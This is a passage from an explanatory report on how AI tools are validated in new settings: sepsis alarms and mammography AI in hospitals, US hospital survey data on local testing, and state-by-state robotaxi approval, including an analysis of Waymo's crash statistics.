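Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. When they used it, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. A nurse doesn't know which patients will develop sepsis or when, so the hourly test is closer to the decision the nurse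 has to make.

The size of the drop depends on how researchers set up the test. Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 when they assessed individual predictions over the same eight hours, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. The Tufts team started its count two hours after admission and calculated a separate AUROC for each hour, so it compared patients at the same point in their stay. This is harder than comparing a new arrival with someone who has been stable for days.

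The studies also differ on how to handle the alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient, and found that doing so for eight hours would substantially reduce their number. When the Tufts team simulated an eight-hour silence, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The team suspects that an early false alert often silenced the one that would have come shortly before sepsis began. A hospital that silences alerts should test the system locally with the silencing turned on.

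Treatment may also come before the alarm. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests, a model that uses those orders can raise its score without giving the doctor any new information. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite a study at Michigan by Kamran and colleagues, who found that Version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment.

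Version 2 does better on this test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it detected, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. At Mass General Brigham, excluding predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition. Excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability there may reflect what doctors already suspected.

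### A sepsis model that transferred well

Duke University built a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, for its own emergency department. Duke's account of introducing it, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, cautioned that the experience might not carry over to other places. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested the model on 205,005 past emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The model's AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

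This is strong evidence that a sepsis model can keep its accuracy in a new health system. The study did not isolate the reason, but the setting probably helped. Sepsis Watch went from one emergency department to four others, and Epic's model also does best in emergency departments. These departments see many people with minor problems, whom a model can easily rank below the seriously ill. The result is little evidence of how Sepsis Watch would do on a cancer ward. Duke researchers also took part in the study, so it was less independent than the tests of Epic's model. It used records from 2020 and 2021 instead of live data.

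Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which was much lower, at 0.177 to 0.252. This area is roughly the share of alarms that are correct (precision), averaged across all levels of sensitivity (recall). Averaged this way, about 18% to 25% of Sepsis Watch's alarms would be correct.

Such a score is better than it looks, because guessing would score only as high as the base rate. Epic's version 2 scored 0.24 at Mass General Brigham, where guessing would have scored 0.03. But a model's AUROC can be almost unchanged at a new hospital even when most of its alarms there are false. Before switching the model on, Summa would need to know how many alarms its nurses could handle, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

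### A software update on a mammography machine

A claim can fail on different equipment even when the patients stay the same. The Scottish study of Mia, the breast-screening system that needed local tuning, covered 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. Mia ranked their images well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the vendor's preset threshold, it would have called back 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% called back by the screening service.

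The researchers gave the vendor a sample of local images to set a new threshold. They then noticed that Mia's call-back rate had jumped partway through the period, on a different date for each of four machines, and that each jump coincided with a software update on the machine. Mia's monthly call-back rate was between 8% and 13% before the update and between 24% and 39% after it. Mia had not changed, and the radiologists' own rates stayed below 10% throughout.

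With separate thresholds for images taken before and after the update, Mia would have called back 13.0% of women and found 277 of 303 cancers. The first radiologist to read the images called back 5.4% and found 261. Local tuning therefore solved most of the problem, but a hospital that had tuned Mia once without rechecking it would have been unprepared for a routine update to another company's product.

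Later work found that a new threshold is not always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a system from the company iCAD on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites that used Siemens, GE and Philips machines. With one threshold for all three, the system flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but only 5.0% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines.

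Separate thresholds cut the total number of flagged images by almost a third, but the system still missed 8 of those 33 cancers. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the weakness. There were few cancers, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used to test them, so even the improved figures may be optimistic. The researchers conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

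### From accuracy to better care

A model can be less accurate than its vendor claims and still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments that introduced a vendor's sepsis alarm. The alarm was less accurate in practice than the vendor had reported, but its alerts prompted staff to hold a short team meeting about the child. Children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average than before and their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the antibiotic result was borderline statistically significant.

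The 30-day death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) before the alarm to 4.7% (52 of 1,114) afterwards. This difference could be due to chance. The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could also have contributed. Even if the new arrangement sped up care, the team meetings may have mattered as much as the model, so a hospital that copied the software without the meetings might not get the same benefit.

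The evidence for adults is weaker. According to a review by Dutta and colleagues, only one study suggests that Epic's sepsis model improves patient outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after one health system introduced an alert based on the model. But they identified patients from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues point out that a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's care improves.

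## How do hospitals test AI locally, and which ones do not?

A hospital can learn from a published study how a sepsis alarm performed elsewhere, but it needs its own records and staff to find out how the alarm will perform on its wards. The sensible first steps are those that are cheap and put no patient at risk.

### From old records to live use

The hospital first writes down which patients the system will cover, who will see its output, what that person should do, what counts as the outcome and what result it would accept. This step requires no data, and it can show that the vendor measured something other than what the hospital needs to know. Epic, for example, dated sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. Fixing the definition early also stops anyone from later choosing one that makes the system look better.

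The hospital next runs the model on the records of past patients. This exposes technical faults that can't be found in a written plan, such as a blood test stored under an unexpected code. The hospital then compares the scores with what happened to each patient to measure the model's accuracy on the local mix of cases.

The MHRA advises hospitals to check groups of patients separately where they can, because an overall figure may hide a failure. Suppose a sepsis alarm caught 240 of a hospital's 400 past sepsis cases, or 60%, as the vendor claimed. It might still have caught only 32 of the 80 patients aged 80 or over (40%), compared with 208 of the 320 younger patients (65%).

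The hospital can now choose the score that triggers an alarm, which determines how many alarms nurses must handle. If a hospital with Michigan's results admitted 50 patients a day, the system would flag about nine of them, of whom about one would develop sepsis. A ward manager can judge whether the nurses have time for nine alarms a day. The MHRA adds that a hospital adjusting a system to local conditions must not let its performance fall below safe levels.

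Old records are tidier than live ones. A test result stamped 9 a.m. may not have reached the ward until 11, and someone may have corrected a diagnosis a week later. A silent trial reveals such delays and gaps because the model can use only the data available at the time. It also shows whether patients or equipment have changed since the old records were made, as it did for Google's mammography system in London. Youssef and colleagues note that a silent trial can replace the test on old records when a hospital has none, and cite a model for COVID-19 patients as an example. If someone tunes the model on data from the trial, the hospital needs new cases to test the revised version, since a model tends to look better on the cases used to adjust it.

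Staff don't act on alarms during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether they will ignore the alarms, trust them too much or neglect other patients while responding. To find out, the hospital has to switch the system on, preferably in one ward at first, and compare the results with those from wards still working without it. Youssef and colleagues stress that teams respond differently to the same recommendation, so the results in the second ward may differ from those in the first.

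A staged launch lasts a few weeks or months, which is too short to reveal slow drift. Monitoring can detect it, but someone has to decide when to repeat the full test. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) recommends a fixed schedule, with frequent tests at first and extra tests after a safety incident or a change in equipment or procedures. It also recommends software that checks the model's inputs and outputs for unusual shifts. A schedule alone is not enough, because an annual test could come months too late when patients change suddenly. At least one large academic hospital had to switch off Epic's first sepsis alarm after COVID-19 changed the hospital's mix of patients, and alerts per patient rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals.

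A hospital also can't rely on the AI vendor to report every change. The update that disrupted the Scottish breast-screening system came from the maker of the mammography machines, so the hospital itself has to link its maintenance records to its AI tests.

If the model does poorly on a repeat test, the hospital can adjust the threshold or stop using the model. It usually can't retrain it. Hellmeier and colleagues point out that only the manufacturer has the necessary access and knowledge, and that changing a medical device can have regulatory consequences. They also warn that repeated testing is practical only if the hospital can get confirmed outcomes with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. A hospital is unlikely to test often if a doctor has to read hundreds of charts each time.

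### Should local tests replace external ones?

Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to validate a model before using it and again at regular intervals, instead of treating external validation as the standard for judging it. Researchers are supposed to follow an external validation with a study of whether the model is useful in practice, but they rarely do, so external validation has become the last test before hospitals start using a model.

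Youssef and colleagues consider external validation, which tests a model on a dataset from elsewhere, a poor final test. Many models use information about both the patient's body and how the hospital operates, such as which tests its doctors order. Such a model will not work equally well everywhere, and they suggest that perhaps it should not. External validation also can't show how local staff will use the output, or whether the benefits will justify the cost and disruption. They instead draw on machine learning operations (MLOps), the discipline of running models at scale, whose practitioners routinely monitor and retrain models after release.

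Testing AI locally would be hardest for hospitals with the fewest resources. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that large academic centres can test AI tools rigorously, but a small community hospital is more likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor's assurances. They also doubt that thousands of organisations should each do the same work. They argue that a hospital doesn't assess every new doctor's competence from scratch because it can rely on a state licence. The comparison is useful but limited, because a doctor who moves to a new hospital will probably notice that it reports blood tests in different units, while a model may not detect the change.

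Small hospitals also have few cases. Hellmeier and colleagues acknowledge that when an outcome is rare, there may not be enough data left to test a model after tuning it. A hospital that sees ten cases a year can check whether the software runs but will learn very little about its accuracy.

External studies also protect hospitals that will never do their own. Michigan's local validation of Epic's first sepsis alarm also served as an external validation for every other hospital, including those with no data scientists. If hospitals didn't publish their results, each would have to discover a bad product on its own, perhaps after signing a contract. Local tuning makes published results less useful to other hospitals, because each ends up with a slightly different model.

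Hellmeier and colleagues, some of whom work for a German company in the medical device business, propose keeping both external validation and local testing. A model would need at least one external validation before certification, followed by a test on past records at each hospital and repeat tests after that. This is better than Youssef and colleagues' proposal to replace external validation. They argue convincingly that a pass elsewhere is not enough reason to go live, but they don't address the fact that a clear failure elsewhere is still a good reason not to buy.

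### How many American hospitals test?

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology. The association sends it to the chief executives of all US hospitals and asks for the person who knows most about the subject to answer. Since 2023, the association has asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their "hospital or health system", both for accuracy and for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms among patients of one race.

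In the best-known analysis, Paige Nong and colleagues studied responses from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. According to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

Yet in the same survey, the share of hospitals that test for accuracy can be 80%, depending on how many of its models a hospital must test to be counted. The table covers hospitals that use predictive models.

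| Share of hospitals that tested | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few of their models | 80% | 82% | 73% | 74% |
| All or most of their models | 63% | 71% | 45% | 57% |

The second row comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Nong's figures nearly match that row, so they probably count only hospitals that tested most of their models. A hospital that tested one of its ten models belongs in the first row but not the second.

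The small difference that remains may come from how analysts treat blank and "don't know" answers. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether they had tested any models for accuracy, and only about 3% said they had tested none. Leaving out the "don't know" answers would raise the share that had tested from 82% to 96%. That would be too generous, because a hospital that doesn't know whether it tested its models can't rely on the results.

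Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 66% of hospitals using AI models had tested most or all of them for accuracy in 2024, compared with Huang's 71%. They included hospitals whose models run outside the main record software, which may explain some of the gap. For most or all of their models, 47% of these hospitals tested for both accuracy and bias and monitored results after launch, while 33% did none of the three.

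The true rates may be lower than these, because only about half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and hospitals that neglect their AI may have been less likely to answer. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't answer were more often small, rural and independent. The analysts gave more weight to respondents that resembled these hospitals, but this can't correct for differences that the survey doesn't measure.

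### Which hospitals test least?

Whether a hospital tests its AI models depends more on whether it belongs to a larger health system than on its size. The table shows, among hospitals that use models, the share that reported testing all or most of them in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
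| Non-profit | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the accuracy figure fell from 44% to 41% for independent hospitals and rose from 66% to 76% for hospitals in health systems.

But only about 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in their record software in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems. Combined with the table, these shares suggest that roughly one in five hospitals in each group uses predictive models without reporting that it has tested most of them. More than two-thirds of American hospitals belong to a health system, so most of the hospitals with this gap do too. Helping only small independent hospitals would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

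Hospitals that build their own AI tools report local testing more often than those that use tools from their record software vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is likely because a hospital able to build a model also employs people who can test one. Yet models bought from a vendor need local testing more, because the vendor's evidence comes from somewhere else, while a model built in-house already draws on local patients. Healthcare Dive reports that testing was also most common among hospitals that predict risks for inpatients and less common among those that use AI for outpatient follow-up or billing. This fits the stakes reasonably well, although Nong's team warned that outpatient models can also perpetuate bias.

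The survey doesn't record how good a hospital's test was, whether it took place before launch, or what the hospital did about a bad result. A hospital could answer "yes" after following 5,000 patients with a careful definition of the disease, or after glancing at a vendor's dashboard. The wording also lets a hospital count a test done elsewhere in its health system, although Epic's first sepsis alarm performed unevenly within a single network. This may inflate the figures for hospitals in health systems, so their lead over independent hospitals could be smaller than it looks.

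Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Their study did not cover local testing, but Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three regular checks on their predictive models had already adopted generative AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks separately about local tests of generative tools, including tests of whether the text they produce is useful.

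### What official guidance asks for

In Britain, the law requires vendors to supply medical devices with defined levels of performance, but the MHRA's advice on local validation is only best practice. The MHRA advises hospitals to agree on the tests with the vendor during procurement. Besides accuracy checks and a silent trial, it recommends a stress test to check that the system can deliver results fast enough for the local workflow.

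The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published the main American guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes clinicians and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to make more frequent checks on tools that drive clinical decisions than on administrative ones, and to arrange for vendors to warn them of updates that might require another test.

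The guidance is sensible but loose. It sets no minimum sample size or pass mark, and it recommends that hospitals make sure tools are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data". Read literally, the "and/or" allows a hospital to tune a model and never test the result.

When Palmieri and colleagues wrote about the guidance, the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. They expect it to matter in court anyway, because judges may use it to decide what reasonable care requires. That could make things difficult for hospitals that can't afford to comply, although courts may take their limited resources into account.

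In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on this work. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training across an organisation, but does not validate individual AI products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks, though the organisation had run its own AI oversight system for four years. Three weeks is enough to inspect policies and records but far too short to repeat the tests behind every model in 18 hospitals. The certificate is a sign that a health system has a process for checking AI, but it is not evidence that any particular alarm works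 there.

### Tools and shared laboratories

Software can do some of the work of local testing. Slob, Akhmad and colleagues (2025), in *FAIVOR*, describe a "push-button" tool from the Netherlands that runs inside the hospital, so patient data need not leave it. The developer packages the model with the software it needs and registers a description of it in an online catalogue. The hospital downloads the package, runs it on a local dataset and gets summary statistics on its patients and performance measures such as positive predictive value. In the first demonstration, the developers of a model that predicts how rectal cancer will respond to treatment used the tool to test their own model.

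FAIVOR is still in development and can't yet handle medical images. It also requires the developer to package the model, which a company that guards its software may refuse to do. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) proposes a way for large medical centres to test imaging products on local scans, using computers separate from their clinical systems. It names patient privacy, intellectual property and the differing technical demands of each product as the main obstacles.

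Epic also offers open-source software for validating models on a hospital's own records. A vendor's tool is convenient because it fits the record system, but the hospital should still choose how to define the disease and how to count, because no tool can make these decisions or confirm a doubtful diagnosis.

Hospitals could also share the work of testing. CHAI has proposed a network of private assurance laboratories that would vet AI products for many hospitals. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the Biden administration favoured this approach and the Trump administration opposes it. The worry is that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. Palmieri and colleagues would prefer an authoritative national system, but they recognise that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, would need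 a much larger budget to cover all AI in health care.

A laboratory, whoever runs it, could check a vendor's figures on large and varied groups of patients, compare rival products and publish the failures. This would most help the independent hospitals that now test least. But its results would be external validation for any hospital whose records it did not use. A small hospital would still need to confirm that the software reads its data correctly, set a threshold its nurses can manage and monitor the software's performance after launch.

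## What does place-by-place approval of robotaxis check, and does safety carry over between cities?

Robotaxi companies in the United States open one city at a time, but they mostly get permission from the state rather than from each city. Many states bar their cities from regulating robotaxis at all. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, gives Texas and Florida as examples. California issues its own permits, which override local ones. Washington and Illinois were considering rules that would leave cities some authority, but by July 2026 bills had failed in both, and in at least five other states, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*.

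Traditionally, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and local governments regulate the use of roads. A robotaxi's software is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so all three have some claim to regulate it. Congress has not passed a law to settle the matter.

Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and is both vendor and deployer. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it began opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

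### California's two agencies

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may charge passengers. An application to the DMV must state the operational design domain (the industry's name for the operating envelope), which covers the area, types of road, speeds, weather and hours. To approve it, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules do not define that phrase, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

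Waymo's latest expansion shows how the two reviews work together. The company wanted to carry paying passengers in San Diego, Sacramento and much more of the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, and to add a new vehicle, the Ojai. The dates below come from CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | The DMV approves the larger area and the Ojai |
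| 28 January 2026 | Waymo sends the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan |
| 17 February | The period for comments ends, with 29 responses in favour and two protests |
| 1 May | CPUC staff ask for more about children riding alone and about major disruptions |
| 15 May | Waymo replies |
| 14 August | The CPUC approves the plan, with immediate effect |

The operating conditions in Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), the company's request to the commission, include every type of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. They exclude driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Apart from the map, this description was the same as the one the DMV had approved in March 2025, so on paper San Diego differed from San Francisco only in its location.

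The safety plan that the CPUC reviewed is about passengers. Waymo had to explain how passengers would find the right car, get in and out safely, reach a staff member during a ride and make a complaint. It also had to explain how it would respond to a hostile person inside or outside the car, and how all this would work for passengers with disabilities. CPUC staff checked whether the plan was complete. They did not measure how the cars drive in San Diego, because state law makes the DMV responsible for that.

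San Diego's transit agency raised a local safety concern that stalled robotaxis would block streets or trolley tracks. It pointed to a power cut that had stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco the month before. It also argued that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say. CPUC staff ruled all of this out of scope. They said taxi competition and local control were policy questions for a separate proceeding, and road safety was the responsibility of the DMV, which had approved the area two months before Waymo's filing. The staff partly addressed the safety concern in their own questions in May, when they asked how Waymo protects riders and the public during a major disruption. They accepted Waymo's description of its response teams and procedures.

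The approval took six and a half months, compared with six to eight weeks for each of Waymo's two previous expansions. It covers 18 counties, with about 40,000 square miles and 25 million residents according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy. Nearly all of the extra time was spent on paperwork about passengers.

California has since made the DMV's part stricter. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, requires a company to drive 25,000 test miles in autonomous mode "throughout the intended operational design domain" before adding a geographic area. The company must also submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The evidence can come from road tests or simulation, and the DMV may ask outside experts to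 review the safety case. The same requirements apply to six other changes, including a new vehicle model, a new type of road and a rise of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed.

This comes closer to a local check than anything else in American robotaxi law, but the rule sets no minimum number of miles for any one city. In a territory as large as Waymo's, 25,000 miles would average less than one mile of driving per square mile. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in five days. That mileage is enough to find a junction the software misreads or a street missing from the map, but far too little to measure a crash rate. The company does the driving and reports the results, so the DMV still judges safety from documents.

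The DMV can also cut the number of cars after launch, or restrict them by place, speed or weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If it saw trouble on San Diego's trolley tracks, it could therefore close those streets to robotaxis without stopping the service in San Francisco.

### Texas, New York, Boston and Washington, D.C.

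Texas asks for much less before launch. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. To get one, it acknowledges a written statement of requirements, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The vehicle must be able to obey traffic law, be able to reach a safe state if the system fails, have a recording device, comply with federal law, and be registered and insured. The company also certifies that it has given the state its plan for dealing with emergency crews. The authorisation is free, never expires, covers the whole state and requires no test in any particular city.

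After launch, Texas can suspend or restrict an operator whose cars have caused or are likely to cause serious bodily injury. It first gives the company time to correct the problem, and it is unlikely to act on lesser complaints. Austin can't set conditions of its own. The city's *Autonomous Vehicles* lists three companies with cars in service (Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox) and how residents can contact them.

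In New York City, a company needs a state testing permit and then a city one costing $5,000 a year, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. To carry paying passengers, it also needs a taxi licence. Waymo tested eight cars there with a specialist behind the wheel and reported no collisions, according to West Side Spirit's *Waymo's Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire*, but its permits expired at the end of March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had already dropped a plan to allow commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state because "the support was not there", according to a statement from her office quoted in Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Eight supervised cars without a collision are weak evidence of safety, but the governor's office cited no safety evidence for its decision.

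Boston once came closer to a real local test. In 2017 the city let a start-up, nuTonomy, test its car with a safety driver in an industrial park, at first only in daylight and good weather. The city allowed harder conditions and more streets as the company completed agreed numbers of miles. The scheme tested whether the car could cope with Boston's streets and weather, but the required distances, a few hundred miles at most, were too short to show how often it would crash. By 2025 the debate was about jobs as well as safety, and city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a study of robotaxis' effects and a human safety operator in every car.

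Washington, D.C. is not part of a state, so its council decides whether to allow driverless taxis. A bill to allow them drew more than 80 witnesses to a ten-hour hearing in July 2026. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes how, by November, the bill's sponsor had tightened its fleet limit to 200 vehicles per operator and added a deadline for wheelchair access and a right for rideshare drivers to organise. A committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that members and activists had argued over job losses as well as public safety. A city has good reason to consider its drivers' livelihoods, but neither a refusal on those grounds nor Texas's permission to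 operate in Austin is evidence of how safe the cars are in that city.

### Germany and Britain

Under a German law passed in 2021, the federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state then separately approves the "defined operating area", meaning the particular roads on which it will run. The state authority checks whether those roads suit the vehicle's approved capabilities and whether the service would endanger or obstruct traffic. The authority is comparing a system's stated limits with the conditions in which it will be used next, which nobody did for Ariane 5. This requires documents and knowledge of the roads, but not a local crash rate. Waymo will need operating area approval to run driverless cars in Munich, where it planned to start mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers in the autumn of 2026, according to AFP's *US robotaxi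 firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

In Britain, national authorities judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service under the Act's permit scheme also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The local authority can block the service, but it doesn't have to repeat the driving tests and may care more about congestion or wheelchair access.

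### What Waymo does before it opens a city

Authorities mostly review documents, so the company does most of the local testing. Waymo first drives its cars manually through the streets to build a detailed map, and its staff look for local traffic laws and driving habits that the software needs to handle. This work resembles a hospital's installation check. It can expose a missing lane or an unfamiliar sign, but it does not show how well the system drives.

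Next, the software drives while a trained person sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. According to R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, Sacramento residents saw such cars for months before the state's approval. Supervised driving is less cautious than a hospital's silent trial because the software controls the car. Unlike in a silent trial, nobody can observe what the software would have done after a person takes over, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation.

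Simulation can also vary a scene from the road, for instance by having a pedestrian step out a second earlier. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with more than 100 million autonomous miles on public roads. A simulator can easily produce rare events, but only those someone has thought to include, and it may get a local detail wrong.

The company then removes the human driver and expands in stages. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon test without a safety driver in San Diego, Denver, Tampa and Las Vegas, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. By early September it was admitting public riders a few at a time in San Diego, Denver and Tampa.

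Waymo told the CPUC that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments" but that it still completes "a thorough validation process" before going driverless in any new area. Waymo evidently thinks local checks are worth doing, even though it has commercial reasons to move fast. But it did not tell the commission what results count as passing, so outsiders can't tell how close its technology came to failing in a given city.

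### Do the crash figures carry over?

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. In its filing, Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes, fewer serious-injury crashes and fewer crashes that set off an airbag. Its researchers have also published the method and results in journals.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers all 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. The rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes were all lower than the human benchmark by more than chance could explain. The drop in collisions between vehicles at junctions contributed most to the overall reduction. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes of this type than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

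Those figures combine cities, so they can't show whether a good record in one city carries over to the next. Suppose a company's cars have 60 injury crashes over 100 million miles in its established cities, where human drivers would have had 300. In a new city, they have 9 over 2 million miles, where human drivers would have had 6. The combined total is 69 crashes against an expected 306, or 77% fewer, even though the cars had 50% more injury crashes in the new city than human drivers would have had.

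An earlier paper by the same team does separate the cities. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers. For police-reported crashes, the rates were 2.1 and 4.7, and the reduction was statistically significant in Phoenix and San Francisco separately. Los Angeles then had too few miles to draw a conclusion. Phoenix has wide, straight roads and little rain, while San Francisco is dense, hilly and often foggy, so a significant reduction in both is good evidence that much of the system's skill transfers.

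Waymo's record is weaker evidence about cities where it has not yet launched. The company chooses where to go and launches only after its own local validation, so its record shows how the cars do in places where Waymo has decided they are ready. It cannot show what would happen if Waymo skipped the validation. The published comparison also ends before Waymo opened most of its 14 cities, and it covers surface streets but not motorways. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* that Waymo later had to suspend motorway service after its cars entered construction zones.

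Crash data for a new city takes a long time to build up. At the human rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, California's 25,000 test miles would average 0.07 injury crashes. A test with no injury crashes therefore wouldn't show whether the cars were five times safer than people or somewhat more dangerous.

### Why the human benchmark has to be local

Whether a robotaxi is safer than human drivers depends as much on their crash rate as on its own. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in a quiet city and six in a busy one. A robotaxi with three per million miles in both cities would have half the human rate in the busy city but a rate 50% higher than the human one in the quiet city. Against a single national benchmark of four, it would look 25% safer than people in both. Sepsis alarms have a similar base-rate problem.

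A benchmark for the whole city may still be too coarse, because robotaxis spend much of their time in busy central districts. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) adjusted the human crash rates to match the parts of each county where Waymo's cars drove. Depending on crash severity, the adjustment raised the rates by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the county that includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

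These adjustments are sensible, but they mostly make Waymo look better, and Waymo employees made them. The same is true of a correction for minor human crashes not reported to the police, which raises the human crash rate by an amount researchers can only estimate. The crash counts are easier to trust because companies must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check them, but the mileage comes from Waymo. A comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury liability claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers, but it was only partly independent because Waymo staff co-wrote it.

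Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has argued that such mileages are too small to show whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. NACTO complains that city staff rarely get the data they need to judge safety or congestion on their own streets. The reductions in injuries are large enough that a modest bias in the benchmark would not erase them. But a city that wants to know about its own roads has to rely on totals the company chooses to publish.

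### Failures that depended on local conditions

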